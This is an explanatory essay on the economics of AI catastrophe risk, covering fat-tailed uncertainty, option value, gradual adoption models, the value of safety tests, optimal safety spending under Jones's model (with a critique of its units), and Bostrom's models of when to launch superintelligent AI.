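In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck replies that a dollar may be extremely valuable to someone close to starvation but cannot be infinitely valuable. He uses a deliberately harsh model in which T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. In one version, a dollar does four times as much good when consumption has halved, so after T degrees of warming it does (1 + T)² times as much good as it does without warming. He compares a thin-tailed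 and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. Putting different caps on the value of a dollar in this model gives these averages, where 1 is the value without warming:

| Cap on the value of a dollar | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times normal | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 10,000 times normal | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 times normal | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13.0 | Infinite |

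Any cap removes the infinity, as Pindyck says. With the lowest cap, prevention is slightly more valuable under the thin-tailed distribution than under the fat-tailed one, a possibility he also notes. But under the fat-tailed distribution, prevention is worth 25 times as much with the highest cap as with the lowest, and nobody knows the right cap. Weitzman considers this sensitivity the real problem and the infinity a distraction. He thinks economists should be less confident in any cost-benefit analysis of such a danger. He also thinks a policymaker who finds both kinds of distribution equally plausible should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly assuming a thin tail would lead to much larger losses than wrongly assuming a fat one.

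In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's preferences. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he also examined what it would take to cause a real catastrophe, which he defined as world consumption per head falling to half its current level or less. Because he expected strong growth, consumption would have to fall at least 90% below its projected path.

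Weitzman lists "runaway rogue computers" among the other dangers that might have fat tails. But an AI catastrophe can cause only a limited loss to people alive today. In the break-even example, that loss cannot exceed $3,400 trillion, so the expected loss is finite and the dispute is about the probability. Counting future generations removes that limit, or at least raises it enormously, and the result again depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

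### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

Reason instead argues that governments should pay for research into how sensitive the climate is before they pay for expensive cuts in emissions. Weitzman accepts that waiting to learn would make sense if a government could quickly undo the damage, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere too long for that. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

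Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described it in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as flooding a valley. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment. In both cases, an irreversible step has a hidden disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

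Suppose a safety facility costs $5 billion, which the government cannot recover. The facility has a 50% chance of being useful, and so worth $12 billion, and a 50% chance of being useless. Building it now is worth $1 billion on average, after subtracting the cost. If the government will learn within a year whether the facility is useful, it can wait and build only if it is, which is worth $3.5 billion on average, ignoring interest. Waiting gains $2.5 billion because it avoids a 50% chance of wasting $5 billion. It is the better choice unless the lost year of protection is worth more than that.

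The same arithmetic favours caution when the activity is irreversible. If releasing a technology is equally likely to bring $3 billion in benefits or cause $2 billion in lasting harm, releasing it immediately is worth $0.5 billion on average. Waiting to learn which outcome would occur, and releasing the technology only if it is safe, is worth $1.5 billion on average. Pindyck notes that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Emissions persist, which favours acting early, but the costs of insulating homes and redesigning cars can't be recovered, which favours waiting.

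For AI, option value is a stronger argument for holding back the technology than for postponing safety work. A government usually pays for research year by year and can stop if it goes badly, so only a small part of the money is irrecoverable at any time. Safety research also produces much of the information the government would be waiting for. If nobody studies the danger during a two-year delay, officials may know little more at the end of it. The case for waiting is stronger for large, specialised facilities that might become obsolete.

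### Slow adoption of a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the economy can switch from the old technology to the new one. If a disaster reveals the harm, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

Write N and O for a sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g with the matching letter for how fast each grows. Let p be the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, a the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, k the chance that a sector cannot switch back, h the damage as a multiple of N, and r the discount rate. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when:

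N − O > p × a × k × [O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1) × N/(r − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the value of what the sector would then lose, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage beyond the output of the new one.

In their example, p starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in an earlier survey of AI researchers, because the model also covers lesser harms. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors could not switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The technology looks safer with each year that passes without a disaster, so p falls to about 8% after 20 such years, and more sectors switch as it falls.

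With a discount rate of 4% and the old technology growing at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should therefore spread more slowly, because its harms grow as fast as its abilities and because, when growth is close to the discount rate, delaying the benefits reduces their present value only a little.

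This result is fragile. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the condition gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so the paradox disappears. The model also requires growth below the discount rate, which rules out the 10% growth Jones considered. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and say the parameters are hugely uncertain. The case for gradual adoption is more robust than the estimate of how many decades it should take.

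They also find that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. If harms show up only in real use, and a government can withdraw the technology afterwards, learning is a reason to adopt it sooner. It can even be worth releasing a technology that the government expects to do slightly more harm than good in its first years, because the government can withdraw it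 if the results are bad and otherwise keep it for many years of benefits.

If adoption is irreversible, the government's best choice depends on its starting view. An optimistic government should slow down so that it can learn more before committing fully. A pessimistic one, which would otherwise have stayed out, may want to try the technology on a small scale. If laboratory research can reveal the harm, a trial in real use adds no information, so there is no reason to try the technology early in order to learn.

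Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, but that they can miss what happens when millions of people adapt to a technology. The line between testing and real use is not always clear, since the attack on Hugging Face began as a test.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping the scale in each period at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and moving the cap as evidence arrives. A company that stays below the cap does so to keep its options open, and under the model's assumptions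 this never makes society worse off on average.

The worst case in this result covers the company's motives and private knowledge. The regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is harmful, so a speed limit doesn't avoid the original problem. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

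### What a test result is worth

A test has value only if its result could change a decision. Suppose an AI system would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and cause a net loss of $60 billion if it is harmful, and that nobody can withdraw it after release. A government that puts the chance of harm at 20% expects to lose $4 billion by releasing the system, so without a test it withholds the system and gains nothing.

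Now suppose a test would catch 90% of harmful systems and pass every safe one. The government releases the system if it passes. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and a 2% chance that it is harmful but passes, so the expected gain is 0.80 × $10 billion − 0.02 × $60 billion, or $6.8 billion. That is the most the government should pay for the test. If the test takes a year, the delay reduces that amount by about $0.2 billion at a 3% discount rate.

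A test that catches only half of harmful systems is worth $2 billion. One that catches less than a third is worth nothing, because the government would still hold back a system that passed.

People with other estimates of the risk would value the same 90% test differently, especially if it also wrongly fails a tenth of safe systems:

| Chance that the system is harmful | Decision without a test | Value of the test | Value with 10% false alarms |
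|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $0.54 billion | $0 |
| 10% | Release | $5.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 20% | Keep back | $6.8 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 50% | Keep back | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the test has no false alarms and costs less than $0.5 billion, everyone in the table should want it, even though they disagree about whether to release the system. The test is worth most to people who are close to undecided. If it can give false alarms, not everyone should want it. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1% would raise it only to about 8% if the system failed the test, and would still be justified in releasing it, so the test is worthless to them.

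Disagreement over the probability matters for regulation because developers may hold a lower estimate than the regulator. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that a tax on expected harm then fails to produce the best outcome, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a restricted trial, then use the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

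## How much to spend on AI safety, and what a late start costs

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones takes this as a rough benchmark for AI. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so similar spending on safety might be worthwhile. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to the pandemic, and he builds a model to work out the right amount for AI.

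### Consumption now against survival later

One person stands for the whole country and divides income between consumption and safety spending. After T years, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. The person chooses the safety spending x that maximises:

u(c) + [1 − risk(x)] × β × V

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the welfare it brings, V is the welfare of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and β discounts V to the present. At the best level of spending:

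u′(c) = −risk′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. As spending grows, each further dollar reduces welfare more and risk less, so there is normally one best amount to spend.

Jones also rearranges the condition into a rule of thumb. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then:

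s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He suggests an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, which is $10 million divided by yearly US consumption of $56,000 per person. Multiplying the three gives 1.8% of GDP.

The full model needs the risk at every level of spending. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his function is equivalent to:

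risk = p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

In the model, p is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that can be mitigated, and ξ is the share of the mitigable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. At the baseline values, spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending cuts it below 0.5%.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
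|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Mitigable share | Half | 0 to 100% |
| Part of the mitigable risk removed by one year's GDP | Half | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk falls due | 10 | 5 to 20 |

He discounts at 1% a year and sets μ, which measures how fast extra income loses value, at 2. The typical American in the model is 40 and has 40 years left to live, but will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, so the calculation reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million.

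With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share rises to 16.9% if the danger is only five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is 20 years away, since spending over more years makes up for spending less in each. It stays above 5% in every variation he reports.

Jones then runs the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Fewer than 2% of the runs fall in between, so the best choice is almost always either no spending or a very large programme. When he lets the risk range up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP.

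### A problem with the units

These results look too high because the model appears to measure the cost of safety and the value of life in different units. The calculation behind this criticism is not from the literature, but readers can check it with a few multiplications.

In the baseline, a person who normally consumes $56,000 a year gives up 15.8% of that each year for ten years, about $88,000 in total. In return, the risk of dying in year ten falls by a third of a percentage point. Survival is worth $7.5 million at that date, or $6.8 million today, so the cut in risk is worth about $23,000, roughly a quarter of what the person gives up.

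The discrepancy comes from mixing one-year and ten-year units. Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period at 1, so one year's GDP counts as 0.1, and he sets the effectiveness of spending to match. But he enters the value of life as 180 years of consumption, which should be 18 in ten-year units. His reduction from $10 million to $7.5 million is a separate adjustment for the years that people will already have lived. Solving his condition with 180 gives 15.8%, 16.9% and 10.2% for dangers 10, 5 and 20 years away, the same as his published figures.

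With consistent units, one year's GDP still removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, but that is worth only about 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar, which achieves the most, returns 42 cents. The best amount to spend on a 1% risk is therefore zero, and spending begins to pay only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The threshold moves with the other inputs:

| Case | Jones's answer for a 1% risk | Risk above which any spending pays, in consistent units |
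|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 2.4% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% | 1.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes a fifth of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| One year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.8% |

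In the last row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival. A 1% risk then justifies spending 2.7% of GDP a year, so even modest concern for future people makes the justified spending positive again.

In the baseline, the value of survival would have to be 2.4 times higher for a 1% risk to justify any spending on safety. Higher incomes after AI would not raise it that much, because with μ at 2, even unlimited income would make a year of life only about a fifth more valuable. Reaching 2.4 times would probably require much longer lives.

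In his introduction, Jones takes the $100,000 that people would pay to avoid a 1% risk and divides it over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5% to 10% of income a year. That reasoning is sound, but $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and in his baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes only a quarter of it.

In the ten-year cases, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. His 15.8% is therefore the right answer for a risk of 10%, and a risk of 5% justifies spending 8.3%. Risks of 5% and 10% are the two medians from the survey of AI researchers that he cites, so anyone who accepts them as ten-year risks can still accept very high spending. But the survey set no deadline, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave much lower figures for the coming decades.

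The simulations change more. Across Jones's ranges, spending nothing is best in about 84% of cases instead of a third. If the risk can be as high as 10%, spending nothing is best in about half the cases, compared with 13% in his results. (The same calculation with his original units gives 33% for the main simulation, which matches his figure.)

The criticism applies to version 0.5 of the paper, from March 2025. A January draft has the same equations and baseline values, and Jones's August slides still include the results. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still supports spending at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeats the 8% average.

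Two economists wrote comments on the paper, and neither discusses the units. But Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* shows the two methods side by side. The rule of thumb gives about $1,000 a person, which he marks with question marks, and the full model gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

### How good the first dollars are

The same correction applies to the rule of thumb and reduces its result from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. That is still tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas optimal spending in the corrected full model is zero at the same 1% risk.

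The two methods give different results for small budgets. With a constant elasticity of 0.01, every doubling of spending cuts the risk by 0.7% of its current level, whether the budget grows from $10 million to $20 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. This makes the first few million dollars a great bargain. In the full model, small budgets are much less effective. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending $10 billion would cut a 1% risk by only 1.1 in a million, less than the 2.9 in a million needed to break even if each life is valued at $10 million.

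A new field of research probably has some cheap early gains, which supports using the rule of thumb for small budgets. But the rule's elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, marked with a question mark in the paper. In most of the full model's solutions the elasticity is around 0.2, though those budgets are several percent of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley assumed that a $400 billion package would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That is about 22 times the 0.0045 points that Jones's function gives for the same money when applied to a 1% risk. The comparison is loose because Shulman and Thornley's package addresses a larger total risk and consists mainly of pandemic defences. Still, the gap is large, and no data on AI safety could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

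### What the world spends now

Current spending is small by any of these standards. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes spending on AI safety and alignment as close to zero percent of world GDP and tiny compared with what the AI industry spends on its own research. It cites a 2024 estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

A field's share of publications is a poor guide to its share of spending, since a theoretical paper may cost almost nothing while a large experiment costs millions. As a rough upper figure, Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP. If 1% to 3% of that went to safety, it would amount to $3 billion to $9 billion a year. Actual safety spending is probably lower, because much of the investment pays for data centres.

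Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment in AI safety colossal. In their model, society would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the very low probabilities that Yann LeCun gives. But that is what people would pay to have the danger removed, and the right amount to spend also depends on whether the spending reduces the danger, just as a patient who would pay $100,000 for a cure might be right to spend nothing on a drug that doesn't work.

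Several critics doubt that money could buy much safety. Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asks how much risk reduction a dollar is supposed to buy. The reader adds that many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse, and that $100 billion a year could amplify any mistakes they are making.

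These opinions are not measurements, but they bear on the model's most important input. Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective. He suggests slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

He also claims there that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. If that is a yearly budget, his function, once its units are made consistent, gives a return of about 42 cents per dollar at a 1% risk and about $2.10 at a 5% risk. So that budget is easy to justify for someone who accepts the AI researchers' median as a ten-year risk, but hard to justify for someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects no cheap early gains.

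### Asteroids as a comparison

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what governments have paid to prevent another unlikely catastrophe, an asteroid impact. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of one that was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

She estimates that without these efforts, the yearly risk of an asteroid fatal to the US, or to a substantial part of it, would be 2.4 in a million, and she guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which prevents about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. At a generously estimated cost of $3 billion, the government paid about $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in the AI model.

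That estimate treats an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed every American. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, still far below the official values. With $750,000 instead of $7.5 million, spending on AI safety would be worth the money only if the risk were at least 24%.

But past budgets are weak evidence of what protection is worth. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it, so the government may be spending less than people want. She suspects that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge, and expects this to be worse for AI, where there are no orbits from which to calculate the risk. She also notes that Congress and the president kept asteroid spending in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending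 on AI risk.

Spending is also low because asteroid defence protects everyone, whoever pays for it. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing. AI safety research has the same problem. Suppose a group of countries with a combined economy four times that of the United States shared the bill and valued lives in proportion to their incomes. Each person would pay a quarter as much for the same protection, and the break-even risk would fall from 2.4% to about 0.6%. A 1% risk would then justify the spending, which it would not if the United States paid alone.

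### Starting three years late

Jones's risk function can also be used to value postponement. For example, a government might face a 5% risk ten years from now and spend 8% of GDP a year on safety, which is close to the best amount when calculated in consistent units. Over the ten years, it would spend 80% of one year's GDP, lowering the risk to 3.94%.

If the government starts three years late and still spends 8% of GDP a year, it spends a total of 56% of one year's GDP before the danger arrives. The risk is then 4.20%, so the delay adds 0.26 percentage points, or about 880,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. A one-year delay adds 0.08 points and a five-year delay adds 0.46.

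The delay also saves three years of payments, $13,400 a person. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the size of the original risk:

| Risk with no spending | Added by the three-year delay | Expected US deaths | Value of the lost protection per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 177,000 | $3,500 |
| 5% | 0.26 points | 884,000 | $17,600 |
| 10% | 0.52 points | 1.77 million | $35,300 |

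At a 5% risk, the delay causes a net loss of about $4,200 per person, or $1.4 trillion for the country. At a 1% risk, it produces a net gain, even though it adds 177,000 expected deaths. The delay saves $4.6 trillion, which could prevent about 457,000 deaths elsewhere at $10 million each if the government spent the money that way.

### When later money makes up for the delay

The government might instead raise its spending to 11.4% of GDP for the remaining seven years. Total spending is then again 0.8 of a year's GDP and the risk is 3.94%, the same as if the programme had started on time. The delay adds no risk in this model because the risk depends on total spending by year ten, not its timing.

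Squeezing the payments into fewer years costs the equivalent of about $1,900 a person with μ at 2, because each extra dollar given up in the same year hurts more than the last. Interest at 3% on the postponed payments is worth about $1,700, which nearly offsets this. In this version of the model, a three-year delay is almost harmless even though the risk is 5%.

That result requires money to work equally well in a hurry. Research usually doesn't speed up in proportion to its budget, because teams duplicate one another's work and new staff need training. Suppose that 8% of GDP a year buys as much progress as before, but that doubling a year's spending less than doubles the progress. A government that catches up on all the missed spending then faces these losses:

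| Progress in a year if its spending doubles | Risk added by the delay | Expected US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0 | 0 |
| 1.68 times | 0.07 points | 237,000 |
| 1.41 times | 0.14 points | 463,000 |
| 1.19 times | 0.20 points | 679,000 |
| No more than before | 0.26 points | 884,000 |

In the middle row, progress grows with the square root of spending, so spending 43% more each year gives only 20% more progress. Seven years at that higher rate produce as much progress as 8.4 years at the normal rate. To match ten years of progress at the normal rate, the government would have to spend 16.3% of GDP a year, and its total spending would be 43% higher than if it had started on time.

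In the last row, additional yearly spending achieves nothing, so a government that tries to catch up ends up no safer than if it had never tried. The estimates of zero and 0.26 points are therefore the two ends of a range, and they differ in how well money can replace time, which Jones's model doesn't include as an input.

### Research that must be done in order

The losses can exceed 0.26 points when each stage of research depends on the results of the one before. A team can't test a method for detecting deception in AI systems until somebody has invented it. Engineers can't correct its failures until the team has found them, and companies won't rely on it until the corrections work.

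Suppose there are four such stages, each of which takes two and a half years regardless of funding and provides a quarter of the programme's total reduction of 1.06 points. A government that starts on time finishes the last stage just as the danger arrives. One that starts three years late has time to finish only two stages, so the delay adds 0.53 points, or about 1.8 million expected deaths. If the research is useless until all four stages are complete, the delay adds the full 1.06 points.

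The damage from a late start depends on how much time there is to spare. A three-year delay that does harm if the danger arrives after ten years does none if it arrives after 13. Since nobody knows the date, a late start reduces the chance of finishing in time, and the expected loss is an average over the possible dates.

Late research also has advantages. Researchers can study existing systems instead of guessing at their design, and they may have better tools. With square-root returns, a government that catches up on its spending would lose nothing from the three-year delay if research became about 16% more productive every year. If productivity grew faster, starting late would be better. Higher productivity can't help with a stage that takes a fixed time unless the better tools shorten that stage.

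Some inputs are also much quicker to obtain than others. Computing power accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A government can rent computers within months if capacity is available, but training a researcher takes years. A safety programme that spends mainly on computing could therefore catch up faster than one that depends on scarce people, provided it already has enough people to use the computers.

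When research must be done in order, only the first stage needs funding early. Suppose that stage takes 5% of the budget. A government that funds it on time and postpones the other 95% until the results arrive loses none of the 1.06 points, because the later stages could not have begun any sooner.

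## Postponing AI deployment to gain safety

The spending models treated the date of the danger as fixed. If the danger comes from launching a particular AI system, whoever controls the launch can postpone it, which gives safety researchers more time. But if the system would save lives, some people it could have saved will die during the delay.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies the trade-off between speed and safety in launching AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, while a failed launch would kill everybody. He compares the choice to a heart patient's, who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and perhaps die first. He counts only people alive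 today and offers the models as illustrations, without recommending a policy.

In his simplest model, the only options are to launch now or never. People have 40 years left on average without the technology and would have 1,400 with it. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below 97%. The answer changes a great deal if people can wait.

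### Deriving the best launch date

The timing model needs five inputs:

- m0 is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or 0.07%.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.
- ρ is the discount rate. It covers only pure time preference, because the model already includes the chance of dying.

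(In earlier formulas, r was the discount rate.)

After t years, the risk at launch is p = p0 × e^(−rt). Write C for the value of life after a successful launch, which is 1/(m1 + ρ) discounted life-years. For each person still alive, waiting a little longer has three effects, given here as yearly rates:

- The person gains ordinary life, worth 1.
- The risk falls by r × p, which is worth r × p × C.
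- The person may die before the launch, and otherwise reaches it later, which costs (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p) × C.

Waiting is worthwhile until the two gains only just cover the loss. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

The best launch time is when the risk has fallen from p0 to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the initial risk p0 is already below the threshold p*, launching at once is best. For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, p* is 18.6% and the best delay t* is 0.67 years, or eight months.

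The wait depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. With no discounting, Bostrom's results include:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12 months |

The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace. If safety progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

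### Why discounting lengthens the wait

One might expect an impatient planner to launch sooner. In this model, a higher discount rate usually means a later launch, unless life afterwards would be much better than life now. The table assumes that the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Discount rate | From 20%, later life as good as now | From 50%, later life as good as now | From 50%, later life twice as good |
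|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Without discounting, a successful launch multiplies a person's remaining life by 35, from 40 years to 1,400. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years are worth 18 discounted years and the 1,400 are worth 33, because most of the added years are centuries away. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, so there is less reason to risk launching early. For the same reason, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%.

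If later life is twice as good as life now, the launch also improves the years just after it. Each year of waiting postpones that improvement, and a higher discount rate makes the postponement a greater loss. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that the effect of discounting reverses once later life is about 23% better than life now.

Better living conditions can't justify every early launch, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy them. With a 3% discount rate and the same safety progress, p*, the highest risk at which launching is justified, never exceeds 34%, however good later life is. A planner who starts from a 50% risk should therefore wait at least 3.6 years.

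Bostrom also allows for the possibility that each added year of life is worth less than the one before, just as each added dollar of income is. If later life is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, this adjustment, based on estimates from health economics, lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a 50% risk and from zero to 1.1 years for a 20% risk.

### How many people die during the wait

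The model appears to overstate the number of deaths in the first years of a delay, though this criticism is not from the literature. Its death rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population.

Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now, but the model spreads their deaths evenly over time. For a wait of a few years, the current death rate is the relevant one.

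Using an annual death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.1%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But even at 1.1% a year, the best wait would be almost eight years. The correction matters less when safety work is fast. If the risk halves every year, the wait rises from 2.6 years to 4.3. Bostrom's more elaborate models use the same 2.5%, so their waits are probably too short too.

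Averages also hide a conflict between people. With no discounting and 10% safety progress, someone who has a 10% chance of dying each year should favour launching at any risk below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old gains almost nothing from a launch this year instead of next year. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Concern for relatives could work in either direction, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

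### Pausing after the system exists

Safety work may not reduce the risk at a steady rate. It will probably speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and perhaps to help them. Bostrom therefore divides the time into phases:

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First months with it | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
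| The next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | No end | 2% |

With these numbers, the risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months and by 48% in the first 1.3 years. In one scenario, the system is five years away and ordinary progress is 10% a year. The best pause after it arrives is then 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%. (These results assume a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and some aversion to risk.)

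Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where he assumed that progress slows down. Nobody has measured how fast the risk would fall at that stage, so the exact lengths mean little. A more plausible claim is that a month of work on the finished system is worth more than a month several years earlier.

If the planner can also speed up development, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In the scenario with a 20% risk, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, accepting a risk of 10.5% at launch. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Keeping to the original schedule would lower the risk to 8.2% but delay the launch by four years.

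This result holds only if the late burst of progress is just as large when researchers have had no time to prepare, which is unlikely if each stage of research depends on the one before. The model leaves out that dependence, so its case for hurrying is much weaker than its case for pausing late.

The best pause also depends on people's other risks of dying. For an 80% risk, with the system available now and 10% progress in the five-year phase, the best pause is 6.3 years. It falls to 4.8 years if ordinary mortality doubles, for example because weaker AI systems help people make weapons. If new medicine cuts mortality to the level expected after a launch, the best pause rises to 8.9 years, or 22.5 years with a 1.5% discount rate.

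### What safety tests add

In the last of his models, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails such a test 30% of the time.

The best plan is then a rule that depends on the results, not a fixed date. In the scenario where the system is five years away and progress is 10%, the average pause is under five months if the system arrives with a 1% risk, and 5.6 years if it arrives with a 99% risk.

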